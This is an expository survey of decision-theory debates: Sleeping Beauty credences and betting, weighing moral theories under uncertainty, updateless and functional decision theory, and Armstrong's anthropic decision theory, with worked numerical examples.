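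Suppose the first of two boxes holds $1,000. The second holds $2,500 if a predictor, who is right 75 per cent of the time, expects the agent to take only the second box, and is otherwise empty. Taking only the second box is worth $1,875 on average and taking both is worth $1,625, so the best policy is to take only the second. An ordinary follower of causal decision theory (CDT) takes both. But the predictor could reach this accuracy by tossing a coin and sometimes simulating the agent. If the coin lands heads, he fills the second box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the second box only if the simulated agent takes just that box.

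If the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation, she is in Beauty's position, since she chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder has credence 1/3 that she is the simulation. If she is, and she cares about the real agent's money, taking one box gains $2,500. If she is not, it costs $1,000. She therefore expects to gain about $167 by taking one box, and does so while still following CDT. A halfer's credence is 1/4, so she expects to lose $125 by taking one box and takes both.

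Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors who don't run simulations and to choices that depend on the agent's choice in more complicated ways. The method requires the dependence to be continuous, which rules out a predictor who fills the box only if the agent is certain to take just one box. They show that in some discontinuous problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief reconciles CDT with the best policy.

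### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

Nearly all of this work assumes that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that this goal would have her stake everything she owns on tails at every opportunity. If she could bet at even odds on Sunday and at each awakening, she would finish with eight times her wealth after tails and nothing after heads. Repeating the experiment would eventually bankrupt her. A more sensible goal, known as the Kelly criterion, is to maximise the long-run growth of her wealth.

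A Beauty with this goal bets nothing on Sunday. If she stakes a fraction b of her wealth on tails at each awakening, one heads experiment and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − b)(1 + b)². This is highest at b = 1/3. A thirder who maximises growth at each awakening also stakes 1/3, so she has no reason to depart from her plan. Abramowitz also proves that she is safe from Dutch books if she accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow.

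A halfer who judges each bet separately can lose money whichever way the coin lands. Suppose that a Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by 2 after tails and 0.65 after heads, and that a bet at each awakening multiplies it by 0.68 after tails and 1.5 after heads. She considers both bets good, since 2 × 0.65 and 0.68 × 1.5 are greater than 1. But if she starts with £100, she ends with £97.50 after heads and about £92.50 after tails.

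This strengthens the case against the causal halfer, since her losses no longer depend on a questionable goal. However, an evidential halfer would count the second bet twice after tails, find that 0.68² × 1.5 is less than 1, and refuse it. She applies the same condition as the thirder. Growth betting therefore doesn't change the two good pairings, as expected, because the logarithm of her wealth is additive across bets.

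Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, gives several arguments for 1/2. One answers Elga's appeal to frequencies with a game that pays £1 on heads and £2 on tails. A third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that the coin lands heads a third of the time. This shows that the proportion of awakenings that follow heads need not equal the probability of heads. A thirder can reply that Beauty, unlike the gambler, is trying to work out which awakening she is in.

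Zhang challenges Elga's main argument by developing a point from Marc Burock. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, Beauty learns that the coin is still untossed when she hears that it is Monday. In the original experiment she does not learn this, so her credence in heads need not be 1/2. The two cases do differ, but people usually have credence 1/2 in heads for a fair coin whether or not somebody has already tossed it out of sight, so a halfer has to explain why the timing matters here.

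Zhang holds that CDT is unsuitable for this problem, partly because Beauty's Tuesday decision is still in the future on Monday. A causal halfer who foresaw the Dutch book could also decline to take part in the experiment, but having to protect herself from her own later choices does not show that those choices are rational. If EDT is the right theory, only the halfer avoids the Dutch books in the standard problem, and the paper concludes that the answer is 1/2. With the white and black rooms, however, an evidential agent can still be Dutch-booked, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

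*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also defends 1/3. It introduces an outsider, Prince Probability, who knows that the researchers will wake Beauty at least once and has credence 1/2 in heads. He then enters the laboratory and finds her awake. If he was equally likely to visit on either day, his chance of finding her awake was 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so ordinary updating lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. The paper argues that Beauty, who also knows that she is awake now, should agree with him.

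A halfer can reply that the prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. But the two can now tell each other everything they know, and on the halfer's view they should still disagree about the coin. John Pittard argued in 2015 that halfers should accept such disagreements as rational.

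## Weighing moral theories by credence, 2000 to 2014

In 2000, Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, a book about people who know the facts of their situation but not what morality requires of them. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether it would be wrong to go to the restaurant.

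Catholic theologians had argued since the sixteenth century about what to do when Church authorities disagreed on a moral matter. Lockhart and his successors treated moral doubt as a decision problem. Jacob Ross in 2006, Andrew Sepielli in 2009 and William MacAskill in his 2014 thesis, the source of much of the 2020 book, all explored weighing rival moral theories by the agent's credence in each. MacAskill and colleagues think that if Alice simply makes up her mind instead, she should distrust the result, because in psychological studies people who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

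### Expected choiceworthiness

The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. If an agent has credence P(Tᵢ) in moral theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A by that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = P(T₁)CW₁(A) + P(T₂)CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ)CWₙ(A).

This is Boutilier's "expected expected utility" with moral theories in place of a user's possible utility functions. The table applies it to three options and two theories.

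| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness | The same, with theory 2 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 8 | **8** | 324.8 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 | **400** |

Somebody who follows the more likely theory picks A. Somebody who maximizes expected choiceworthiness picks B, which is not the best option under either theory. If morality always requires the best option, a person who picks B is certain that she is doing something slightly wrong.

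MacAskill and colleagues defend such choices with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one dose of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a woman, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole dose would restore Anne to half of full welfare, or Charlotte to full welfare. If Susan splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half. She is sure that welfare should be added up, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If full welfare is 100, giving Anne the whole dose is worth 50 on either view, giving it to Charlotte is worth 0 or 100, and splitting it is worth 49 or 98. Giving it all to either patient would risk a grave wrong to avoid a small one. Splitting it is worth 73.5 on average, compared with 50 for either alternative, so Susan should split the dose.

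More generally, they argue that an agent should treat moral doubt like doubt about facts. It makes sense to assign a probability to a moral theory even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7.

Doubt about facts and doubt about morality can also be hard to tell apart. Sophie is certain that she should not eat a person, in the moral sense of the word, but she is unsure whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If only doubt about facts mattered, she might have to go to great lengths to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken.

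### Theories without a common unit

The last column of the table is a problem for the rule. According to theory 2, C is somewhat better than B, and both are much better than A. Multiplying the theory's numbers by 100 does not change this, because its unit is arbitrary, as it is for any utility function. Yet the average now selects C. If we multiply theory 2's numbers by k, the totals are 6 for A, 4.8 + 3.2k for B and 4k for C. The rule therefore selects A if k is below 3/8, B if k is between 3/8 and 6, and C if k is above 6.

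The average can't be used to choose between options without a way to compare differences in value under one theory with differences under the other. James Hudson raised this problem of intertheoretic comparison in 1989, as did Edward Gracely in 1996. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares it to changing money. Converting pounds into dollars requires an exchange rate but not a world currency, and moral theories typically don't come with an exchange rate.

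Gustafsson illustrates the difficulty with total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. Suppose 8 billion people each have a well-being of 10, and a policy would add a billion more, each with a well-being of 1. The total would rise by a billion and the average would fall from 10 to 9. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, anyone whose credence in the total view is above about one in a billion should support the policy. The average view would then hardly ever affect their choices.

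Sepielli suggested in 2009 that we could put moral theories on a common scale by using a case where they agree. In a fixed population of 8 billion, adding one unit of well-being to every life raises the total by 8 billion and the average by 1, so we might count these as the same gain. But in a population of 16 billion, the same reasoning makes one unit of average well-being worth 16 billion units of total well-being. The exchange rate can depend on which case we use, and Sepielli abandoned the proposal a year later for this reason.

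Ross worked backwards from judgments about what is rational to do. If a woman facing the options in the table is sure that she should switch from B to C exactly when her credence in theory 2 reaches 0.8, then k must be 1. However, she wanted to use the rule to decide when to switch, and her judgment does not explain why the exchange rate has that value. Some constructivists answer that nothing further needs explaining, because the comparison is whatever she would settle on if she deliberated well about how to act on her doubts. On this view, two people who deliberate equally well might presumably settle on different rates.

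Hudson thought it obvious that nobody could compare the value of pleasure with that of self-realisation. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the case of Rebecca, who has equal credence in each as the measure of a good life. She can live for pleasure, live for self-realisation, or take a middle path that gives up one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. The middle path seems clearly right, and she needs only a very rough comparison to justify it. Suppose it scores 9.9 out of 10 by each standard, and each of the other lives scores 10 by one standard and 0 by the other. The middle path then has the highest average as long as a point on either scale is worth less than about 99 points on the other. But few real choices include a compromise that gives up so little, and without one, the exchange rate between the scales matters a great deal. For theories that cannot be compared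 directly, MacAskill and colleagues propose fixed rules, such as giving every theory the same variance or using a voting rule, and other writers have suggested a bargaining procedure.

### Fanaticism

A theory can take over the decision even if the agent has very little credence in it. If her credence in theory 2 is p, option C has a higher total than B when

k > 4(1 − p)/p.

The multiplier k must exceed 6 if p is 0.4, 396 if p is 0.01, and about 4 million if p is one in a million. A large enough multiplier exists for any credence above zero. Philosophers call it fanaticism when an unlikely theory determines the decision because its stakes are very large. The extreme case is a theory on which some act, such as telling a lie, is infinitely wrong. Any credence above zero in that theory outweighs every finite consideration. If the agent also has some credence in a theory on which the same lie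 is infinitely good, the average is undefined.

Ross used a related feature of the average. A theory on which all options are equally good never affects the ranking. If it rates every option at 5 and the agent has credence 0.9 in it, it adds 4.5 to every total, so the ranking depends only on the other theories. Someone who is almost sure that nothing she does makes a moral difference should therefore act on the small chance that something does. This seems sensible, but the sensitivity to stakes that produces this result also makes the average vulnerable to fanaticism.

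Less exotic theories can have a similar effect. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries who don't give a large part of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. Those who reject his argument should presumably still have some credence in its conclusion, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so it seems that they should give.

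MacAskill and colleagues answer the complaint that this is too demanding. If a person doubts Singer's conclusion because it is too demanding, her low credence already reflects that, and she would count it twice by also holding it against the rule. They add that she may have credence in a view on which spending the money on herself or her family is better overall, so the outcome depends on how likely she finds Singer's view. This weakens the case for giving but may not defeat it. If she has credence 0.1 that not giving loses 1,000 units of choiceworthiness, and credence 0.9 that giving loses 10, the expected loss is 100 from not giving and 9 from giving, so giving is still the better choice under the rule.

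One defence of the average is that ordinary expected utility also has trouble with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, so fanaticism is not specific to moral uncertainty. The *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford leaves open whether we should discount small chances of very large effects, and how policymakers should allow for disagreement about how much the distant future counts. The comparison with ordinary risks is fair, but moral doubt adds a difficulty. Evidence can often show that a physical catastrophe is less likely than people feared, but it is harder to think of evidence that would lower our credence in a strange moral theory from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

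The large number in the table comes from multiplying theory 2's values by 100. This is allowed only because nobody has fixed the theory's unit, and it gives no reason to think its stakes are that large. An opponent of the average could therefore avoid both fanaticism and intertheoretic comparison by not adding the theories' values together.

### My Favourite Theory

Gracely thought that a person unsure which moral theory is right should follow the one they think most likely. Lockhart called this rule My Favourite Theory, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. Gustafsson observes that many people already live by it when they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and act accordingly. Under this rule we choose A in the table, whatever we multiply theory 2's numbers by. Critics who object that the rule ignores how much is at stake are assuming that stakes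 are comparable across theories.

The simplest version of My Favourite Theory, which tells people to follow the moral theory they have most credence in, has trouble with ties. Suppose John divides his credence equally between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may follow either, he could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, following the pro-life view, and punish himself for it on Thursday, following the pro-choice view. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore rule out a tied theory if he has violated it more recently than the others. They also let less favoured theories decide when the favourite permits several options.

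A more serious objection is that the result of the rule depends on how we count theories. Suppose theory 1 has two versions, which differ on a fine point but give A, B and C the same scores. If the agent divides her credence of 0.6 equally between them, each version has 0.3, and theory 2 is now her favourite with 0.4. The rule switches from A to C, although she is as confident as before that A is the best option. Expected choiceworthiness doesn't change, because 0.3·10 + 0.3·10 equals 0.6·10.

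Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues think this makes matters worse. They imagine Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, so she has a credence of 1 per cent in each of 98 versions, which disagree only in rare cases. She has the remaining 2 per cent in utilitarianism. If all 98 versions favour an equal distribution and utilitarianism favours an unequal one, under this proposal she must choose the unequal one, which she is 98 per cent sure is wrong.

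Gustafsson doesn't find this decisive. If the 98 versions obviously belong together, he argues, then there must be a natural way to count theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If the objection is instead that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on another rule, My Favourite Option, which can make her choices cyclic. Suppose she has equal credence in three theories that rank three options as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Two of the three theories put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so a trader could exploit her with a money pump.

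MacAskill and colleagues deny that their objection depends on My Favourite Option, since their own rule sometimes recommends an act that is almost certainly wrong. They reject both My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory because neither could ever recommend that Susan split the dose.

Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory, using an argument that makes no comparisons between theories. His example has two options at each choice, but we can adapt the argument to the table. Suppose a woman has credence 1/2 in each theory and knows that an argument she will read tomorrow will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. She thinks the argument is equally likely to favour either theory. If she follows her favourite theory, she will choose A when the argument supports theory 1 and C when it supports theory 2.

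Suppose theory 1 is true. The probability that the argument will support it is then

(0.6 × ½) ÷ ½ = 0.6.

By theory 1, her plan is therefore worth 0.6·10 + 0.4·0 = 6. Likewise, it is worth 6 by theory 2 if theory 2 is true. A plan to choose B whatever she reads is worth 8 by both theories. Following My Favourite Theory therefore commits her to a plan she knows is worse whichever theory is correct.

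Stronger evidence would remove the problem in this example, since following her favourite theory would be worth 9 if the argument were going to raise her credence to 0.9. She could also resolve today to choose B, much as the absentminded driver could in the bar, but tomorrow she would have to go against her favourite theory to keep that resolution. Gustafsson argues that similar cases also count against My Favourite Option and the voting and rescaling methods that avoid intertheoretic comparisons.

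### Replacing theories with smaller hypotheses

In *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020), Jennifer Carr tried to defend averaging over moral views by having the agent divide her credence among normative hypotheses that are not complete theories, and maximise expected value over those. Alice, for example, might consider hypotheses about how much a child's protection matters compared with her dinner. She would then not have to compare the units of two whole moral systems.

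*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, objects that comparisons between theories aren't the only ones that need justifying. The same need can return in Alice's case. Suppose she can either protect one child or buy herself ten dinners, and thinks it equally likely that protecting the child matters as much as one dinner and that it matters 100 times as much. If she measures value in dinners, protecting the child is worth 50.5 on average, which is more than ten, so she should protect the child. But if she measures value in units of a child's protection, a dinner is worth either 1 or 0.01, which averages 0.505. Ten dinners are then worth 5.05, which is more than one, so she should buy the dinners.

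Alice's credences are the same in both calculations, but the first keeps the value of a dinner the same under both hypotheses, and the second keeps the value of the child's protection the same. She has to choose which value to hold fixed, which amounts to choosing an exchange rate. According to the reply, Carr's method can still work, but Alice would need a reason for her choice.

### Whether moral doubt should guide action

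Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject weighing moral theories by credence. They hold, roughly, that what a person should do depends on what morality in fact requires and on her information about the world, but not on her credences in moral theories. Hedden argued in 2016 that our reasons for wanting a theory of choice under ordinary uncertainty don't apply to moral uncertainty.

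The disagreement is sharpest in a case that involves no trade-off. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks that animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. It seems clear to MacAskill and colleagues that she should order the risotto, because it may be morally better and can't be worse. The sceptics hold that if animal welfare has no moral value, she makes no mistake in ordering the foie gras.

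Weatherson's best-known argument is that hedging reveals the wrong motive. In his view, a good person cares about helping people and keeping promises, and someone who cares only about doing right, whatever that turns out to be, makes a fetish of morality. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person also cares about doing right, because someone who came to believe that an act was wrong and did not mind would be lacking something too. They point out that Weatherson allows a person to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or might be free riding. If she can be unsure which traits count as virtues, she already has a use for a theory of moral risk.

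Weatherson also argues from self-interest. Bob can stop at an art gallery on his way home. He knows that the art is beautiful but will leave him cold, and he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beauty is good for a person even if they get nothing out of it. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake in going straight home. But the visit would take time that Bob could spend enjoying himself elsewhere, so MacAskill and colleagues change the example to two equally long routes home, one of which passes beautiful buildings, and say he should take that one. Some readers may still feel that he can go either way, and the example seems too slight to settle much.

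Harman worries that if doubt about morality can justify or excuse what people do, then a person who is certain that an atrocity is right seems blameless for committing it. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. They distinguish Susan, who has considered all the evidence and arguments available to her, from someone who acts on blind faith. Harman holds that a person who believes a wrong act is required doesn't care enough about the features that make it wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody can ask more of an agent than her best effort to identify those features, even if, in another sense, she would have done better by getting them right.

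A footnote in their book gives a case that is harder for the sceptics to answer. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who will have thought carefully about the moral standing of chimpanzees. It seems obvious that she should buy the letter, read it, and give the drug to the patient her future self favours. But whichever view is true, this is worse than giving the drug to the right patient straight away and saving $5. If she should only ever do what is in fact best, she should not buy the letter.

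A sceptic could accept that buying it is rational but deny that this bears on what Susan morally ought to do. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes the disputed "ought" as a subjective one, which depends on the agent's limited information. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the issue by calling an option "appropriate" and leaving open whether the standard is moral. For decision theory, it is enough that Susan's credences make some choices more reasonable than others.

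### Doubt about the rule itself

If Alice's doubts about morality should affect what she does, it seems her doubts about expected choiceworthiness should too. She may be unsure whether to average across moral theories or follow her favourite one, then unsure how to deal with that doubt, and so on. Weatherson and others have argued that this regress would leave her with no answer.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person who could have doubts at any given level need not be able to have doubts at every level at once. People have limited minds, and few can make sense of doubt at the fourth level. They sketch a rule on which an agent who is uncertain at one level moves up to the next until she reaches a level at which she has no doubts, then does what the theory at that level prescribes. They acknowledge that an agent who is almost certain of a theory could never act on it under this rule.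 The rule also applies to people who don't accept it, but so does every other rule, including "deal with moral doubt however you see fit".

An endless regress can still give the agent an answer if her verdicts converge. Suppose she divides her credence equally between averaging and a cautious rule that scores an option halfway between its average and its worst value. Option A scores 6 by averaging and 3 by the cautious rule. She is just as unsure how to handle this new disagreement, so she applies both rules to 6 and 3, which gives 4.5 and 3.75, and then to those scores, which gives 4.125 and about 3.94. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and the scores approach 4. The scores for C approach about 2.7, and B scores 8 at every level, so she should choose B however far she takes the regress.

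Philip Trammell proved that this kind of convergence occurs under fairly general conditions, provided the rules at every level score options numerically on a common scale. My Favourite Theory does not meet this condition, because it selects an option without giving the options scores that she could average with those from other rules. If she has some credence in that rule, she needs an exchange rate between decision rules as well as between moral theories.

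## Choosing a policy instead of updating, 2009 to 2026

Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the absentminded driver should follow the plan he made in the bar, but they could not explain how he would reach it by reasoning at an exit. In August 2009, Wei Dai proposed a rule on the discussion forum LessWrong that gives a simple explanation. At the exit, the driver repeats the calculation he did in the bar and follows the resulting plan, without asking which exit he has reached.

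The rule became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent who follows it scores each policy open to her by its expected utility, using the credences she had before she observed anything. She then does what the best policy prescribes for her situation. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a later forum post, summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." The driver's policies are the possible probabilities of continuing, and the best is 2/3. Beauty's policies are the prices at which she might buy a coupon, and her best policy is to pay up to £2/3.

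Observations still matter under this rule, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. But they don't change the credences that the agent uses to compare policies.

### Paying the mugger

This has a strange consequence in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $10,000 only if it predicts she would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the money.

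In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai works through the case for an agent who starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves her with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, which averages $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. She therefore pays, even though she can see that the coin landed heads. Omega doesn't have to be very reliable. If it predicts correctly with probability q whatever her policy is, paying is better when

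½·10,000(2q − 1) > ½·100,

which holds whenever q is above 0.505.

An agent who updates first will refuse, because she has nothing to gain by paying once her credence in tails is zero. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT both refuse, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. The article adds that an AI system with this inconsistency would have a reason to modify itself, which is risky.

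In ordinary cases, an updateless agent behaves as if she had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and the logarithm of the probability she gave to the right colour is her score. Her policy contains a prediction for every sequence she might see. Suppose the first ball is red. Among the orders that begin with red, 4/9 continue with red, so the best prediction x for this situation is the one that maximises

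(4/9)·log x + (5/9)·log(1 − x),

which is x = 4/9, the same answer that Bayes' rule gives. She can ignore the orders that begin with white because her prediction after a red ball doesn't affect her score in them. In the mugging, she can't ignore tails, because what she does after heads determines what she receives after tails.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai presented his theory as a design for an AI program. The program treats the universe as a larger program that runs it, perhaps in several places, and compares how the larger program would turn out under each answer it could give to its present input. This first version chose an answer only for the input it had received, which is a problem when copies need to act differently. Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms 1 and 2, each presses button A or B, and they win £10 if they press different buttons. Neither copy can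 tell which button is better without knowing what the other will do.

Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Before looking at its input, the program calculates for every mapping f

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)U(E),

where the sum runs over the possible histories E, and M(f, E) is its estimate of how likely E is if it implements f. It then applies the best mapping to whatever input it gets. In the example, there are four mappings, and two of them win. The copies succeed as long as they break the tie in the same way. Comparing whole policies also helps Beauty in the game with the red and blue rooms, where never pressing the button passed the evidential test. Pressing in both rooms has the higher score, so she presses.

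The difficult part of the formula is M. A program's answer to a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent has to estimate what would follow if that fact were different. Dai assumed that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" could do this and called the underlying question an open problem.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the same difficulty. Under FDT, an agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that her copies, and anyone who predicts her accurately, also compute. She chooses the output that would have the best results wherever it occurs. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory partly by arguing that people who follow it end up better off. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this test in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks that if both boxes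 in Newcomb's problem are transparent, it is rational to take both because this guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million.

Some recent work tries to get similar results without asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent with a single predictive model of both itself and the world. The agent predicts an action's consequences by conditioning the model on that action. If the model represents other agents as working in a similar way, the agent's choice becomes evidence about theirs. The paper describes this as a form of EDT. Such an agent also conditions on what it has seen, so it would presumably refuse to pay Omega. Cooper and colleagues keep CDT but let the agent suspect that she is in a simulation. They also consider self-locating beliefs that cover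 her later choices as well as her present state.

### Three principles for Sleeping Beauty

Stuart Armstrong developed the updateless approach for self-locating problems in his anthropic decision theory (ADT), which he first published in 2011. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford issued the revised version in September 2017. Armstrong describes ADT as the anthropic version of UDT and FDT, but he starts from principles about consistent choice that followers of other theories might also accept, and derives from them what Beauty should pay for a coupon.

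The first principle is consistency over time. An agent can commit to a future decision unless her later self will forget the commitment or have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit to what she will do on Monday and Tuesday, perhaps by leaving money in escrow or by deciding to be a consistent person. But she can't make a commitment on Monday that binds her on Tuesday, because she will have forgotten it by then.

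This principle gives no answer in Bostrom's incubator problem, because there is nobody to make a commitment on Sunday. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two identical people, in identical rooms, if it lands tails. Armstrong therefore adds the irrelevance of outside details. If two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike, however the problems came about. He imagines that a drug has also erased Beauty's memories from before Monday, and that someone offers to sell them back just until she has decided. She has no reason to buy them. The people in the incubator should therefore choose as if an earlier Beauty had instructed them.

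Neither principle is enough if the copies are selfish, because each then wants the money for herself and an earlier commitment does not bind them. Armstrong handles these cases with another principle, the irrelevance of inside details. It applies when two situations allow the same joint decisions and each joint decision gives every agent the same utility in both. The agents should then choose the same way in both situations.

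This is the most controversial of the principles, because it compares joint decisions. A follower of CDT will object that it already assumes EDT's view of identical agents. Armstrong replies that even she would want other people, including her own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents could treat it as a deal. But a follower of CDT can agree that everyone would gain from the deal and still see no reason to keep it when she makes her own choice.

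### What each kind of Beauty pays

The coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Beauty can buy one at price x each time she wakes. How much she should pay depends on what she cares about. A non-indexical agent cares only about some cause, such as shareholder value, and puts all her winnings into it. Total and average utilitarians care about everyone's wellbeing. Armstrong supposes that an unconscious machine sells the coupons, so that the utilitarians don't have to count the seller's gains.

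He distinguishes two ways of being selfish by giving the copies different names, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. If it lands tails, both exist. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about the individual Sleeping Beauty, so she doesn't mind what happens in a world where only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty regards whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same psychology. After tails, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty, as the physically selfish one does.

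| World (probability) | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Highest price | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

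The figures for a non-indexical agent are the same as for the total utilitarian, because both coupons bought after tails benefit her cause. In the standard experiment, consistency over time alone determines the price for her and for both utilitarians, since on Sunday each would want her later selves to follow it. In the incubator, deriving their prices also requires the assumption that outside details are irrelevant.

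The selfish agents' prices depend on the irrelevance of inside details. The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the average utilitarian, so she should pay the same price. The physically selfish agent's expected value is always half the total utilitarian's. Halving an agent's utilities doesn't change her choices, so she should pay the same price as the total utilitarian. The factor of two matters only if an agent's preferences mix these types.

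Armstrong calls the price of 2/3 "SIA-like" and the price of 1/2 "SSA-like", because a causal thirder would pay the first and a causal halfer the second. None of his agents uses a credence about what day it is or which copy she is. They all agree that the coin was fair, and their prices differ only because they value the outcomes differently.

### The size of the outside population

The average utilitarian pays 1/2 only if she cares about nobody except her copies. Suppose she also cares about Ω other people. If the coin lands heads, the loss of x is shared among 1 + Ω people. If it lands tails, the gain of 2(1 − x) is shared among 2 + Ω. She is indifferent when

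2(1 − x)/(2 + Ω) = x/(1 + Ω),

which gives

x = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

The most she will pay is 1/2 when Ω is 0, 4/7 when it is 1 and 9/14 when it is 8, and it approaches 2/3 as Ω grows. In a large population, one extra person hardly changes the number she divides by, so averaging gives almost the same result as adding.

Under SSA, Beauty's credence in tails was 9/14 when she included eight laboratory assistants in her reference class, so the two calculations agree. Armstrong sees changing the reference class under SSA as closely analogous to changing whom an average utilitarian cares about. This makes the reference class less mysterious, since two people can reasonably care about different groups. Average utilitarianism still has the odd implication that a person's price for a coupon should depend on how many strangers there are on the other side of the world.

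### Linkings between different agents

The principles apply only to agents who are strictly identical and know it. Armstrong introduces linkings to cover other agents. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both do the same thing". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true when they both believe it.

In the earlier game, two people can each keep £1 or give it up so that the other receives £3. If both believe that they will choose alike, both give, which makes the belief true. If both believe that they will choose differently, each expects £4 from keeping and nothing from giving, so both keep, which makes the belief false. The belief that they choose independently is also self-confirming, and it leads both to keep the money. Armstrong treats CDT as accepting this belief about how their choices are linked.

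An agent who follows anthropic decision theory (ADT) adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. She won't give up her pound to an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT), because he would keep his own whatever she did.

Armstrong gives the example of two non-indexical Beauties who may value a coupon differently. Each has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing it at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. They can link their decisions, assuming they will decide alike, whenever the price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05. Between those prices neither will buy, so they will act alike, but they can't assume this in advance. If they did, a Beauty who liked the colour might buy when the other would not, and the assumption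 would be false.

The theory is incomplete when more than one linking is available. Suppose that one self-confirming linking gives two agents £7 and £3, another gives them £3 and £7, and independent choice gives them £1 each. Both agents do better under either linking than under independent choice, but they disagree about which to adopt. Identical agents don't have this problem, because neither can gain at the other's expense when they follow the same strategy. Armstrong concedes that ADT needs a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing the gains, and he assumes that there is one. He therefore claims less for ADT than for his three principles, saying only that following it allows certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory.

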